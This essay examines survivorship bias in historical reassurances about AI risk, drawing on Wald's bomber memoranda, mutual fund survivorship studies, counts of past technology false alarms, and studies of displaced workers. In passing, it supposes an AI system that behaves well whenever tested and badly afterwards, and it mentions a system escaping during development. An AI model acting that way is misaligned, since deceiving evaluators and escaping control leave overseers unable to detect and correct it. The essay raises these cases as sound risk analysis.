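# Survivorship bias in expert reassurance about AI: how to detect it and correct for it

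## What survivorship bias is and where it can enter a reassurance about AI

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived some process, when survival is related to what is being measured. For example, averaging the returns of only the funds still open today overstates how well funds do, because the funds that closed had mostly done badly. Judging a new business's chances of success from founders' memoirs is the same error, since few people write memoirs about firms that failed early.

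Experts' public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) can contain the same error. A reassurance is an expert's statement that AI's dangers or disruption will probably be small, manageable or outweighed. Experts often support reassurances with history, arguing that people feared earlier technologies and then adapted. That argument is weaker than it sounds if it draws mainly on technologies, workers and experts that came through well. Whether it does is a question of fact. An alarm based on a list of disasters raises the same question about how its examples were selected.

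Survivorship bias is one kind of selection effect, which occurs when the process that puts people or cases into a sample makes the sample differ from the group it is meant to represent. A midday telephone poll that misses people at work has a different kind of selection effect. The target population is the whole group of people or cases that a conclusion is supposed to cover. For the claim that workers adapt to new machines, it is every worker whose job the machines affected, including those who left the trade and those who died before anyone took a survey. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. A speaker who expects AI to turn out like electricity and the internet has chosen a reference class of two successes.

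### What Wald wrote about damaged aircraft

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular telling, American bombers came back with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the military planned to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told the officers to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come back.

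Wald did work on this problem, in eight memoranda written around 1943. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, published them decades later as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. By then, according to the publication's cover letter, analysts had applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by Casselman, points out that the memoranda are dense mathematics and give no advice about armour. Casselman first treated most of the story as plausible reconstruction, but softened that view in a postscript after a colleague showed him a note by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group's research. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable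 each part was. This makes Wallis a good witness for the core of the story, but no witness describes Wald overruling the officers. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the famous picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a conference speaker on web design, who put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005.

The fifth memorandum contains the part closest to the legend, using invented data. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four, for a total of 202 hits. Wald first estimates q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit, assuming that earlier hits do not change it and that enemy fire brought down every lost plane. To find the share of all planes that received two hits, he divides the share of all planes that returned with two hits by q². He does the same for one, three and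 four hits, using q, q³ and q⁴. The four results must add up to the share of planes that were hit at all, which gives q = 0.85.

He then estimates how dangerous a hit is in each part of the plane. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have only 19% of the holes on returning planes. Multiplying the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by the ratio of 19 to 27 gives 0.61, so a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage has 35% of the surface and 39% of the holes, and a hit there brings the plane down only 5% of the time. Because the returning planes have 78 holes in the fuselage and 39 in the engines, anyone who went by the number of holes would have armoured the fuselage instead of the engines, where hits were more dangerous.

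This calculation requires knowing how hits were spread over all the planes that flew, which can't be determined from the returning planes alone. Wald pointed out that if every hole on the returning planes is in one area, it could mean either that the enemy hit nothing else or that every hit elsewhere was fatal. He proposed working out the spread from the known scatter of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. Correcting a reassurance also requires information from outside the sample, such as a list of everyone who started or a count of those who dropped out.

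### Closed mutual funds

Survivorship bias can be measured in finance because researchers have recovered data on many defunct funds. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, assembled records of 2,071 American share funds that operated at some point between 1962 and 1995. By the end of 1995, 725 of them had disappeared, mostly through merger or liquidation, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year.

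Leaving out the dead funds overstates average annual performance by more in longer records, from 0.07% in one-year samples to about 1% in samples longer than fifteen years. Carhart and colleagues attribute this growth to funds typically closing after poor performance over several years combined. In a long sample, a fund had to pass several such reviews for its early returns to be included, but only one for its final-year return. If a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would not grow with the length of the sample. Earlier estimates are similar. Carhart (1997), in a working paper of the same title, cites 0.8% a year from Brown and Goetzmann and 1.4% from Malkiel.

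Survivorship bias does not always make results look better, though. The same survivors-only data make good and bad performance look less persistent from year to year than it is. The direction of the error depends on the question being asked as well as on who is missing from the data.

One way to avoid survivorship bias is to choose the sample before the results are known. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) took every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and tracked it from then on, even if it merged with another fund.

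### The size of the error

A single formula covers the planes, the funds and the experts. Let Y be the outcome of interest, and let S equal 1 for a case that gets observed and 0 for a case that does not. Then:

mean of Y among those observed − true mean of Y = Cov(S, Y) / P(S = 1)

The left side is the bias. On the right, P(S = 1) is the share of the target population that anyone observes. The covariance Cov(S, Y) is the mean of the product SY minus the product of the means of S and Y. It is positive when cases with high outcomes are more likely to be observed and negative when they are less likely.

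The identity follows because the mean among those observed is the mean of S × Y divided by the mean of S, and subtracting the true mean of Y leaves the covariance of S and Y divided by the mean of S. If being observed is unrelated to the outcome, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even when nearly everyone is missing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that the identity is exact and holds for any sample, random or not. It assumes that the recorded values are true, so it does not cover witnesses who misreport their own case.

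The bias also equals the share missing times the gap between the observed and missing averages, a form that is often easier to use. In the fund data, survivors earned 0.10% a month more than the average fund with the same objective and closed funds earned 0.26% less, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. With 35% of the funds missing, the formula gives a bias of 0.13 points a month, which matches the difference Carhart and colleagues report.

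Suppose 1,000 people lived through a technological change, and 600 gained from it while 400 lost. If 20% of the gainers but only 5% of the losers testify about it, there are 120 witnesses who gained and 20 who lost. So 86% of the witnesses report a gain, although only 60% of the whole group gained. In the formula, the mean of S × Y is 0.12, the mean of S is 0.14 and the mean of Y is 0.60. The covariance is 0.12 − (0.14 × 0.60) = 0.036, and dividing it by 0.14 gives a bias of 26 percentage points.

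Nobody in this example lies or exaggerates. If gainers and losers both testified at a rate of 14%, 84 gainers and 56 losers would come forward, and the share of witnesses reporting a gain would match the true 60%. If the rates were reversed, so that 5% of gainers and 20% of losers testified, only 27% of witnesses would report a gain, and a listener would conclude that most people had lost from the change.

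More testimony of the same kind does not reduce the bias. If both rates double, to 40% and 10%, there are 280 witnesses, and 86% of them still report a gain. Meng used a survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between saying one would vote for Donald Trump and being in the data. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

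Nobody can work out this correlation from the sample alone, because the sample contains only the people who got into it, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes. Researchers need an outside benchmark, such as India's official vaccination records in 2021. Compared with those records, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and one with a median of 2,700 overstated it by 14, according to the same paper. Random sampling protects against this because chance, not the respondent's situation, decides who gets in. Under random sampling, the correlation shrinks towards zero as the population grows, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026). The experts in a newspaper article aren't chosen at random, so this protection doesn't apply to them.

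### Where selection can act on a reassurance

Four parts of a reassurance about AI are open to this kind of error.

- People may remember the technologies that lasted and forget those that did harm and fell out of use, which would make past warnings look more mistaken than they were.
- A study that follows only people still in work, or still in the same trade, misses displaced workers, who lost a job because the work or the workplace disappeared.
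- A catastrophe that killed everyone who could have recorded it would leave no witnesses, so any history that someone is alive to read will lack one.
- Journalists, companies and conference organisers may mostly hear from experts whose careers in the field went well, and seldom from those who left it or cannot speak freely.

These filters can compound. In the example above, gainers outnumber losers 3 to 2, but they are four times as likely to testify, so they outnumber losers 6 to 1 among the witnesses. If a journalist is then twice as likely to quote a witness who gained, the ratio in print becomes 12 to 1, and 92% of the people quoted report a gain.

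Survivorship bias comes from an incomplete record, so even a careful and disinterested scholar who relies on that record will get the wrong average. It is easy to confuse with faults in the speaker. Self-interest gives a person, such as someone selling the product in question, a reason to reassure others whatever the evidence. Motivated reasoning means scrutinizing evidence less when it supports a conclusion one would like to be true. Hindsight bias makes a past outcome seem more predictable than it was, so the safe arrival of an earlier technology looks inevitable.

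Self-interest, survivorship bias and hindsight bias need different remedies. A neutral speaker with the same record would remove the self-interest but not the survivorship bias. A complete record would remove the survivorship bias, but a speaker with a stake in the answer could still read it selectively, and its outcomes could still look obvious in hindsight. Correcting for hindsight bias requires forecasts that people wrote down before the event. These problems often occur together. For instance, when a company picks its most contented customers to speak, its self-interest creates a selection effect in the evidence.

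### What a biased sample does to a conclusion

Finding survivorship bias in an argument removes support from its conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In the worked example, most people did gain, although the witnesses overstated the size of that majority.

Three quite different populations of 1,000 would produce the same 140 witnesses:

| People who gained | People who lost | Gainers who testify | Losers who testify | Witnesses who report a gain |
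|---|---|---|---|---|
| 857 | 143 | 14% | 14% | 120 of 140 |
| 600 | 400 | 20% | 5% | 120 of 140 |
| 333 | 667 | 36% | 3% | 120 of 140 |

A listener who hears only the witnesses cannot tell which of these populations they come from. Learning that gainers speak up more readily rules out the first row, but it does not establish the third. The claim that most people must have lost, because only winners talk this way, needs its own evidence. Epistemologists call an objection that breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion an undercutting defeater, and evidence that the conclusion is untrue a rebutting defeater. Survivorship bias is an undercutting defeater, so it leaves the listener with whatever the other evidence supports, which may be optimistic or grim.

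How much force the reassurance loses depends on how much more likely gainers were to testify than losers. With 86% of witnesses reporting a gain, gainers would have to be more than six times as likely to testify for most people to have lost. If a critic shows that they were twice as likely, the estimate falls from 86% to 75%, and the claim that most people gained still stands.

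## Testing the claim that past warnings about technology were wrong

One common historical reassurance about AI is short enough to set out in full. A fair name for it is the argument from overestimation:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

Arguments of this form can be good. If nine out of ten new technologies had proved less dangerous than people feared, and a listener knew nothing else about AI, nine in ten would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI will too. The argument depends on whether past technologies really have that record, and on whether AI is enough like them.

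### Two versions from 2023

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a defence of AI that ran to nearly 7,000 words. He likened the fear of AI to a moral panic (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). In a brief historical passage, he wrote that "every new technology that matters" had set off such a panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples (Andreessen, 2023). For evidence he cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press clippings about feared inventions. He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, so he did not claim that every warning was false. But elsewhere in the essay he suggested that most new technologies, and perhaps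 all of them, have brought far more good than harm.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument later that month. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), he and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute debated Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio in Toronto, opposing the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun told the audience that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press and that the Ottoman Empire banned it. When Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. He also cited the old fear that passengers would not be able to breathe on a train going 50 km/h, and he too recommended Pessimists Archive.

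LeCun has continued to use the printing press comparison. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he used it to answer AI safety concerns at the VivaTech trade fair, after he had left Meta. He used it again in a United Nations keynote, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

### The objection from survivorship

Fire, writing, printing, trains, electric light and computers are all technologies that people kept. Where a warning proved right, people often gave the technology up, as they did with hydrogen airships, so nobody now cites it as an example of how well the world adapted. Andreessen's words "that matters" already exclude some of these technologies, since one that people dropped as too dangerous seldom matters today.

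The examples therefore support only a narrower premise, that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe. This is nearly true by definition. Applying it to AI requires already knowing that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

Citing a large archive of past warnings does not help if its curators chose them because they proved wrong. Pessimists Archive describes its subject as "technophobia and moral panics" and says its sponsors support the project to encourage and defend technological progress. In an endorsement in its newsletter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng praises the site for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". If the site selects innovations because they were beneficial, it will leave out warnings that came true, however many clippings it collects.

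Even a small random sample of past warnings would be better evidence than an archive of false alarms. Suppose one person thinks 95% of past warnings were false and another thinks 70% were. If ten warnings drawn at random all turned out to be false, that would favour the higher figure by about 21 to 1, because the chance of that result is about 60% if 95% were false and only about 3% if 70% were. But someone who goes looking for ten false alarms will find them in either case, so their list favours neither figure.

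The first premise could still be true, since most new technologies may have been much safer than people feared. The existence of regulators is weak evidence against this, though critics sometimes cite it, because a society would want regulators even if only one product in twenty were dangerous.

### How good the replies are

Defenders of the argument can say that the technologies on the list became safe through engineering rather than luck. Vehicle engines caught fire many times, and engineers responded with better designs, firewalls and fire suppression systems. LeCun's main argument against the motion was of this kind. In an interview The Hub recorded before the debate, he compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, a long engineering effort that nobody could have started in 1930, before anyone had built a jet.

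The best reply is that engines became safe because people kept correcting them, but this is a different argument from the original one. If it is true, the people who warned about fire were right, and the safety of later engines is no evidence that they overestimated the danger. Correction also works only if somebody notices the failure, enough survives for another attempt, and the repair carries over to the next version. The fire of 1871 destroyed much of Chicago, but people could still change how they built. An AI system that behaved well whenever anyone tested it, and badly afterwards, would fail the first condition. Judging whether AI meets these conditions requires evidence about AI, which a list of old panics doesn't provide.

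Others reply that existing law already covers much of what AI might do. A lender that must explain why it refused someone credit has to do so whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. This is a fair point about harms that resemble old ones, but it is much weaker for behaviour that no legislator had in mind, and some rules fail even against the harms they were written to address. Anyone who relies on this reply also accepts that earlier warnings were worth acting on, since many safety laws exist because somebody took such a warning seriously.

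One can also reverse the objection by arguing that many new technologies, such as the hydrogen airship, proved dangerous and nobody managed to fix them, so AI, as a new technology, is probably dangerous and beyond fixing. This doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, for the same reason that a list of safe technologies doesn't prove that it is safe. A speaker can reach either conclusion by choosing the examples, so someone has to count both the technologies that proved safe and those that proved dangerous.

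### A procedure for a fair count

A researcher who wanted to know how often past warnings were wrong could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the sources and the period before looking up any outcome. The list might take in every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers, medical journals and parliamentary debates between two dates. Later histories are unsuitable, because their authors knew how things turned out.
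2. Write down each warning as its author put it, with the harm, its size, the date, the probability and any conditions. A person who warns of a one-in-ten chance has not made a mistake when the harm fails to occur.
3. Have two people code each outcome separately, judging the specific claim and ignoring how famous the warning or how popular the technology became. Report how often they agree.
4. Keep separate classes for warnings that people heeded, for technologies that people abandoned before the harm could show itself, and for cases where the evidence is still unsettled.
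5. Count the harms that nobody warned about. The premise concerns how people estimate risk in general, and silence about a real danger is an underestimate.

Even the stock examples are hard to code as right or wrong. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 points out that writing reduced the habit of memorising long poems, machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses became meeting places for revolutionaries. algon33 also thinks that these innovations were worth having and that the predicted ruin was mostly exaggerated. A coder should judge these points separately. The warning that looms would cost weavers their jobs came true, regardless of how looms affected everyone else, but the warning that looms would destroy society did not.

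Selective memory alone can make past warnings seem less accurate than they were. Suppose a complete list holds 100 warnings, of which 30 came true and 70 did not. People remember 65 of the 70 false ones, because they make good stories, but only 3 of the 30 true ones. Of the 68 warnings they remember, 65 (96%) were false, compared with 70% of the complete list.

Here people are about nine times as likely to remember a false warning as a true one. As with the witnesses in the earlier example, the size of the correction depends on that ratio. If the ratio were 2, 92% of all warnings would have been wrong. Most would have been right only if the ratio were above 21.

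Warnings that people heeded add another uncertainty. Suppose people took precautions in 20 of the 70 cases where the harm did not occur. The share of warnings that were false is then 70% if the precautions made no difference and 50% if they prevented the harm every time. Without more evidence about those 20 cases, we can't narrow that range.

### What existing counts have found

The closest thing to a fair count is in a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book by the journalist J. W. Anderson in *Resources*, describes the method. Mazur took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. He then judged each warning using about three decades of further research, and found 18 valid and 13 (42%) false.

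Mazur used cases that Lawless had picked before much of the later evidence arrived. This protects the result from the worst selection bias, although Lawless listed only warnings that had become public issues. The sample is also small, at 31 cases. Even if they were a random draw, the share of false alarms in the larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. That range is barely consistent with the claim that such warnings are usually wrong, and it excludes a share near 96%.

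Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or an advocacy group. Heavily covered warnings were no more or less likely to be true, according to Resources. That counts against treating hype as a sign of a false alarm, which is roughly what the phrase "moral panic" encourages.

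The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has run the best-known project on the other side of the argument, *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, covers fourteen well-known hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the ozone-damaging gases known as CFCs. Its contributors traced warnings of radiation injuries to 1896 and of asbestos disease to 1898. These histories are good evidence that societies can ignore sound warnings for decades. But like Pessimists Archive, the volume cannot show how often warnings are sound, because its editors chose hazards whose harm was already established.

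The project's questions, listed in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), also introduce bias. The first is when the first plausible early warning appeared. Researchers who start from a known harm and search backwards will usually find somebody who warned of it. They won't find the equally plausible warnings from the same years that didn't come true, so the early signal will look clearer than it could have at the time.

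The agency's editors knew about the gap and invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution for the 2001 volume, but received none that they thought suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

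They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. For each, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies, then in journals. They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

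| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

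The four false alarms were the 1977 warning labels on saccharin, the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, the long reluctance of US regulators to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did little damage that year.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count of four false alarms depends heavily on their definition, which excludes alarms that did not lead to regulation. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was false and led parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is not counted because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Including the eleven unregulated alarms would raise the count to 15, and including every case except the 28 real risks would raise it to 60. False alarms therefore make up between 5% and 68% of the list, depending on how a reader treats the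 cases without a clear verdict.

The 28 are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria label highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argues that a study using such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many. Verdicts also depend heavily on who does the coding. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for two alleged false alarms, mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, but class both as real risks.

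Despite these criticisms, the 88 cases show that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is poor evidence that it was one. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by people who thought they were describing false alarms, yet those lists included the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The cases don't show what share of all warnings were false, because a critic of over-regulation has no reason to list a warning that everyone accepts.

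Together, the counts don't support the claim that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, or the claim that they usually underestimate them. The counts cover health and environmental hazards, most of which could harm some people while leaving others to study the results. No count can include a warning of human extinction that came true, so such warnings have to be assessed separately.

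### Leaded petrol, airships and the Year 2000 bug

Some cases are hard to code even with complete records. Leaded petrol is one, because of its timing. American companies began selling it in 1923, and two years later the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Phase-outs began only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Herbert Needleman and David Gee cover the case in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

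A coder working in 1950 could easily have marked Henderson's warning as false, because drivers had used the fuel for a generation and people seemed to have adapted. Coders should therefore state the date of each verdict and put recent warnings about slow harms in the unsettled class. Mazur chose cases a generation old for this reason. Most AI warnings that speakers already describe as failed are a few years old, and many had no date attached.

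The abandonment of a technology is weak evidence that it was dangerous if a better product arrived at the same time. Passenger flights by hydrogen airship ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36 people. The warning that hydrogen could catch fire was right. But the wider claim that nobody could make airships safe was never properly tested, because airships could use helium, which does not burn, and because aeroplanes were about to take over the long routes anyway.

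LeCun himself supplied more cases for this class. In the interview with The Hub, he said that people in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and a nuclear-powered rocket, Project Orion, but dropped both as too dangerous, and that there were many such examples. He was arguing that people will decline to build AI if they cannot make it safe, but he left these technologies off the list he gave on stage that evening.

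The abandoned class can also include undetected false alarms, because people who give up a harmless technology out of fear never find out that it was harmless. Food irradiation was nearly abandoned this way. US regulators stopped approving new uses in the late 1960s, and it took hundreds of animal studies to establish that the food was safe to eat. Nobody has done comparable work on nuclear cars, so a coder should not count them as evidence for either side.

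It is hard to tell whether the warnings about the Year 2000 bug were wrong, because people acted on them. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, governments and companies paid billions, and Russia and the United States worked together to keep a date error from triggering a false missile warning. Little went wrong on the night, and the episode now appears in lists of technology panics.

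Anyone coding past warnings as right or wrong should split the Y2K warning into two claims. The claim that unrepaired programs would mishandle dates was correct, and programmers could confirm it by setting a clock forward. Nobody tested the claim that civilisation would break down, because the repairs came first. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, prepared late and spent little but also came through well. That is the right kind of evidence, although late starters benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone.

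The best way to tell whether a warning was false or precautions prevented the harm is to compare people who took precautions with people who didn't. In 1976, the US began vaccinating people against a feared swine flu pandemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, the campaign reached only 40 million of about 200 million Americans before officials suspended it, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccine cannot have protected countries that never used it, so the feared pandemic was not coming. The experts who recommended vaccination still had reasonable grounds at the time, and a false warning does not prove that the people who gave it were careless.

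### An argument that rests on a mechanism

A better historical case for reassurance doesn't depend on how many warnings failed. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, leaving people and institutions time to adapt. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, but also says what slowed those technologies and why the same causes should slow AI.

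They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. Products for consequential tasks need testing in the real world, where mistakes can be serious, so developers cannot simply run more trials. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for this reason, while a game-playing program could learn chess in hours by playing against itself. Organisations also hold a lot of unwritten knowledge, which developers have to acquire sector by sector.

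Electrification is the main historical example. Productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from putting electric motors into existing factories until they redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give evidence from AI. They surveyed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. And although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The work-hours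 figure is an early measurement, but researchers can repeat it.

Selection can still weaken the historical part of the argument. Electricity, computers and the internet are on the list because they succeeded. This probably strengthens the argument about speed, because including technologies that stalled or never spread would make the average slower still. A bigger worry is that Narayanan and Kapoor may have chosen examples that were slow. A fair test would select technologies by a rule fixed in advance and include software that spread quickly through existing systems. The essay mentions one such case, automated trading, which is thought to have contributed to the stock market "Flash Crash" of 2010. Regulators added safeguards only after the crash.

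Missing cases, however, cannot directly refute the mechanism. If hospitals need years to test a new tool, that holds for AI whether or not electrification was typical. Even with a complete and unbiased history, the argument would still fail if AI removed the bottleneck, for instance by doing the reorganising that factory managers once had to work out for themselves. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how long AI products take to get from the laboratory into ordinary use, and whether that delay is shrinking.

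Whether slow adoption is reassuring depends mainly on where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, so slow deployment limits them. But slow adoption in hospitals and factories should do little to reassure someone who fears that a system will escape during development or that a small group will misuse one. They also present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, which leaves open worse, less likely outcomes. Slow change gives people a chance to respond, but they may not take it. Leaded petrol, for example, stayed on sale for almost a century after Henderson's warning.

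## Counting the workers who lost in earlier transitions

Total employment can recover after machines replace workers without those workers recovering, because other people may fill the new jobs. If a town loses 300 factory jobs and a warehouse later hires 300 school-leavers, employment has fully recovered even if none of the factory workers ever works again. The totals therefore support the common reassurance that more people are employed than ever after two centuries of machines taking over work, but they don't show what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

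Totals and averages, such as the employment rate or average wage, show whether the labor market recovered. To find out whether the workers who lost their jobs recovered too, researchers have to follow the same people from before the job losses to years afterwards, including those who stop working or move away. They also need a comparison group of similar people who kept their jobs, because some workers would have retired or taken a pay cut anyway.

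### How averages hide the people who lost

In a hypothetical trade with 100 workers, 50 earn 20 a day and 50 earn 10. Employers buy a machine, dismiss the lower-paid half and cut everyone else's pay by 10%. Average pay in the trade rises from 15 to 18, although no worker gained. Dropping the lower-paid workers from the calculation raised the average by 5, and the pay cut lowered it by only 2. The trade's average is the same whatever happens to the dismissed workers, but a researcher who follows the original 100 would include them. That researcher would find that average pay fell from 15 to 9 if the dismissed half found no other work, or to 12 if they all found jobs that paid 6.

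Something similar happened in American manufacturing areas after imports from China surged in the 2000s. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau records to track the areas and their workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, growth in other industries more than replaced the manufacturing jobs that the most exposed areas had lost. But the people who had held those jobs did not, on average, recover. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or take lower-paid work.

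Economists had expected workers hurt by trade to move to places with more jobs, but these workers became less likely to move. According to Autor and colleagues, the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first job in the US. Anyone who counted only jobs would have wrongly concluded that the workers hurt by trade had adapted. Automation may cause larger or smaller losses than trade did.

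### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The American telephone exchange is a clearer case of automation. In 1920 operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. The switches took over most of the local operators' work in more than half of the network.

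Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to telephone operators and to younger women who entered the labour market later. Most smaller cities each switched to dialling all at once, but at quite different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. The main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940.

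Following the operators was difficult because women usually changed their names when they married. Some earlier researchers had linked census records only for women whose marital status stayed the same. Using only those women would have biased this study, since a woman who lost her job might have married as a result. Feigenbaum and Gross found women under their married names by using family trees that the public had compiled on a genealogy website. They gave more weight to the kinds of women whom the family trees tended to miss.

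They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and compared both groups with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. For later cohorts, they compared young women in each city before and after the switch.

| Group | Outcome | Estimated effect of the switch to dialling |
|---|---|---|
| Operators aged over 25 | In work at the next census, ten years later | About 7 percentage points less likely |
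| Operators aged 16 to 25 | In work ten years later | About 3 to 4 points less likely, with more uncertainty |
| Operators who were still working | Typical pay in their occupation | About 5% lower |
| Later cohorts aged 16 to 25 | Working as operators | 0.66 points lower |
| Later cohorts aged 16 to 25 | In work of any kind | 0.03 points higher, give or take about 0.8 |

Both parts of this result matter for reassurances about AI. The next generation found work, mostly as typists, secretaries and restaurant staff. But older operators, who had the most invested in the job, did worse, and a count of how many young women had jobs in 1940 would miss them.

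The margin of error in the finding for later cohorts is slightly larger than the number of operator jobs that disappeared, so it remains just possible that employment fell by the same amount. Feigenbaum and Gross also could not rule out a change of up to 10% in young women's wages. Cities adjusted less well if they depended heavily on manufacturing or if the Great Depression had left demand for labour weak.

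Operators made up only about 2% of employed young women, so the case is limited evidence for either optimism or pessimism about AI. Displaced workers may find it much harder to get new jobs if many occupations shrink at once. But the operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs that AI might affect, so other workers may have more time to prepare.

In 1933 the US Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs when two cities switched to dial telephones. A year after the switch, 51 had work again, 18 of them at the telephone company. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less. A reporter who visited only workplaces would have missed the other 27.

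### Pay and death rates after mass layoffs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), the best-known study of displaced workers' pay, used wage records that Pennsylvania employers had to file for unemployment insurance. It covered workers born between 1930 and 1959 who had been with the same employer since at least 1974, and looked at those who left between 1980 and 1986. The study counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce was by then more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. The comparison group was long-serving workers who kept their jobs throughout.

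Six years after a mass layoff, the workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their earlier pay. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. Those who left manufacturing for another sector lost 38%, while those who found another manufacturing job lost about 20%.

The workers' pay had started to fall behind about three years before they left, as the firms got into trouble. If Jacobson and colleagues had compared against only one year of earlier pay, they would have found a loss nearly 50% smaller. A survey that asks people to compare their current pay with what they earned just before losing a job is likely to understate the loss for the same reason.

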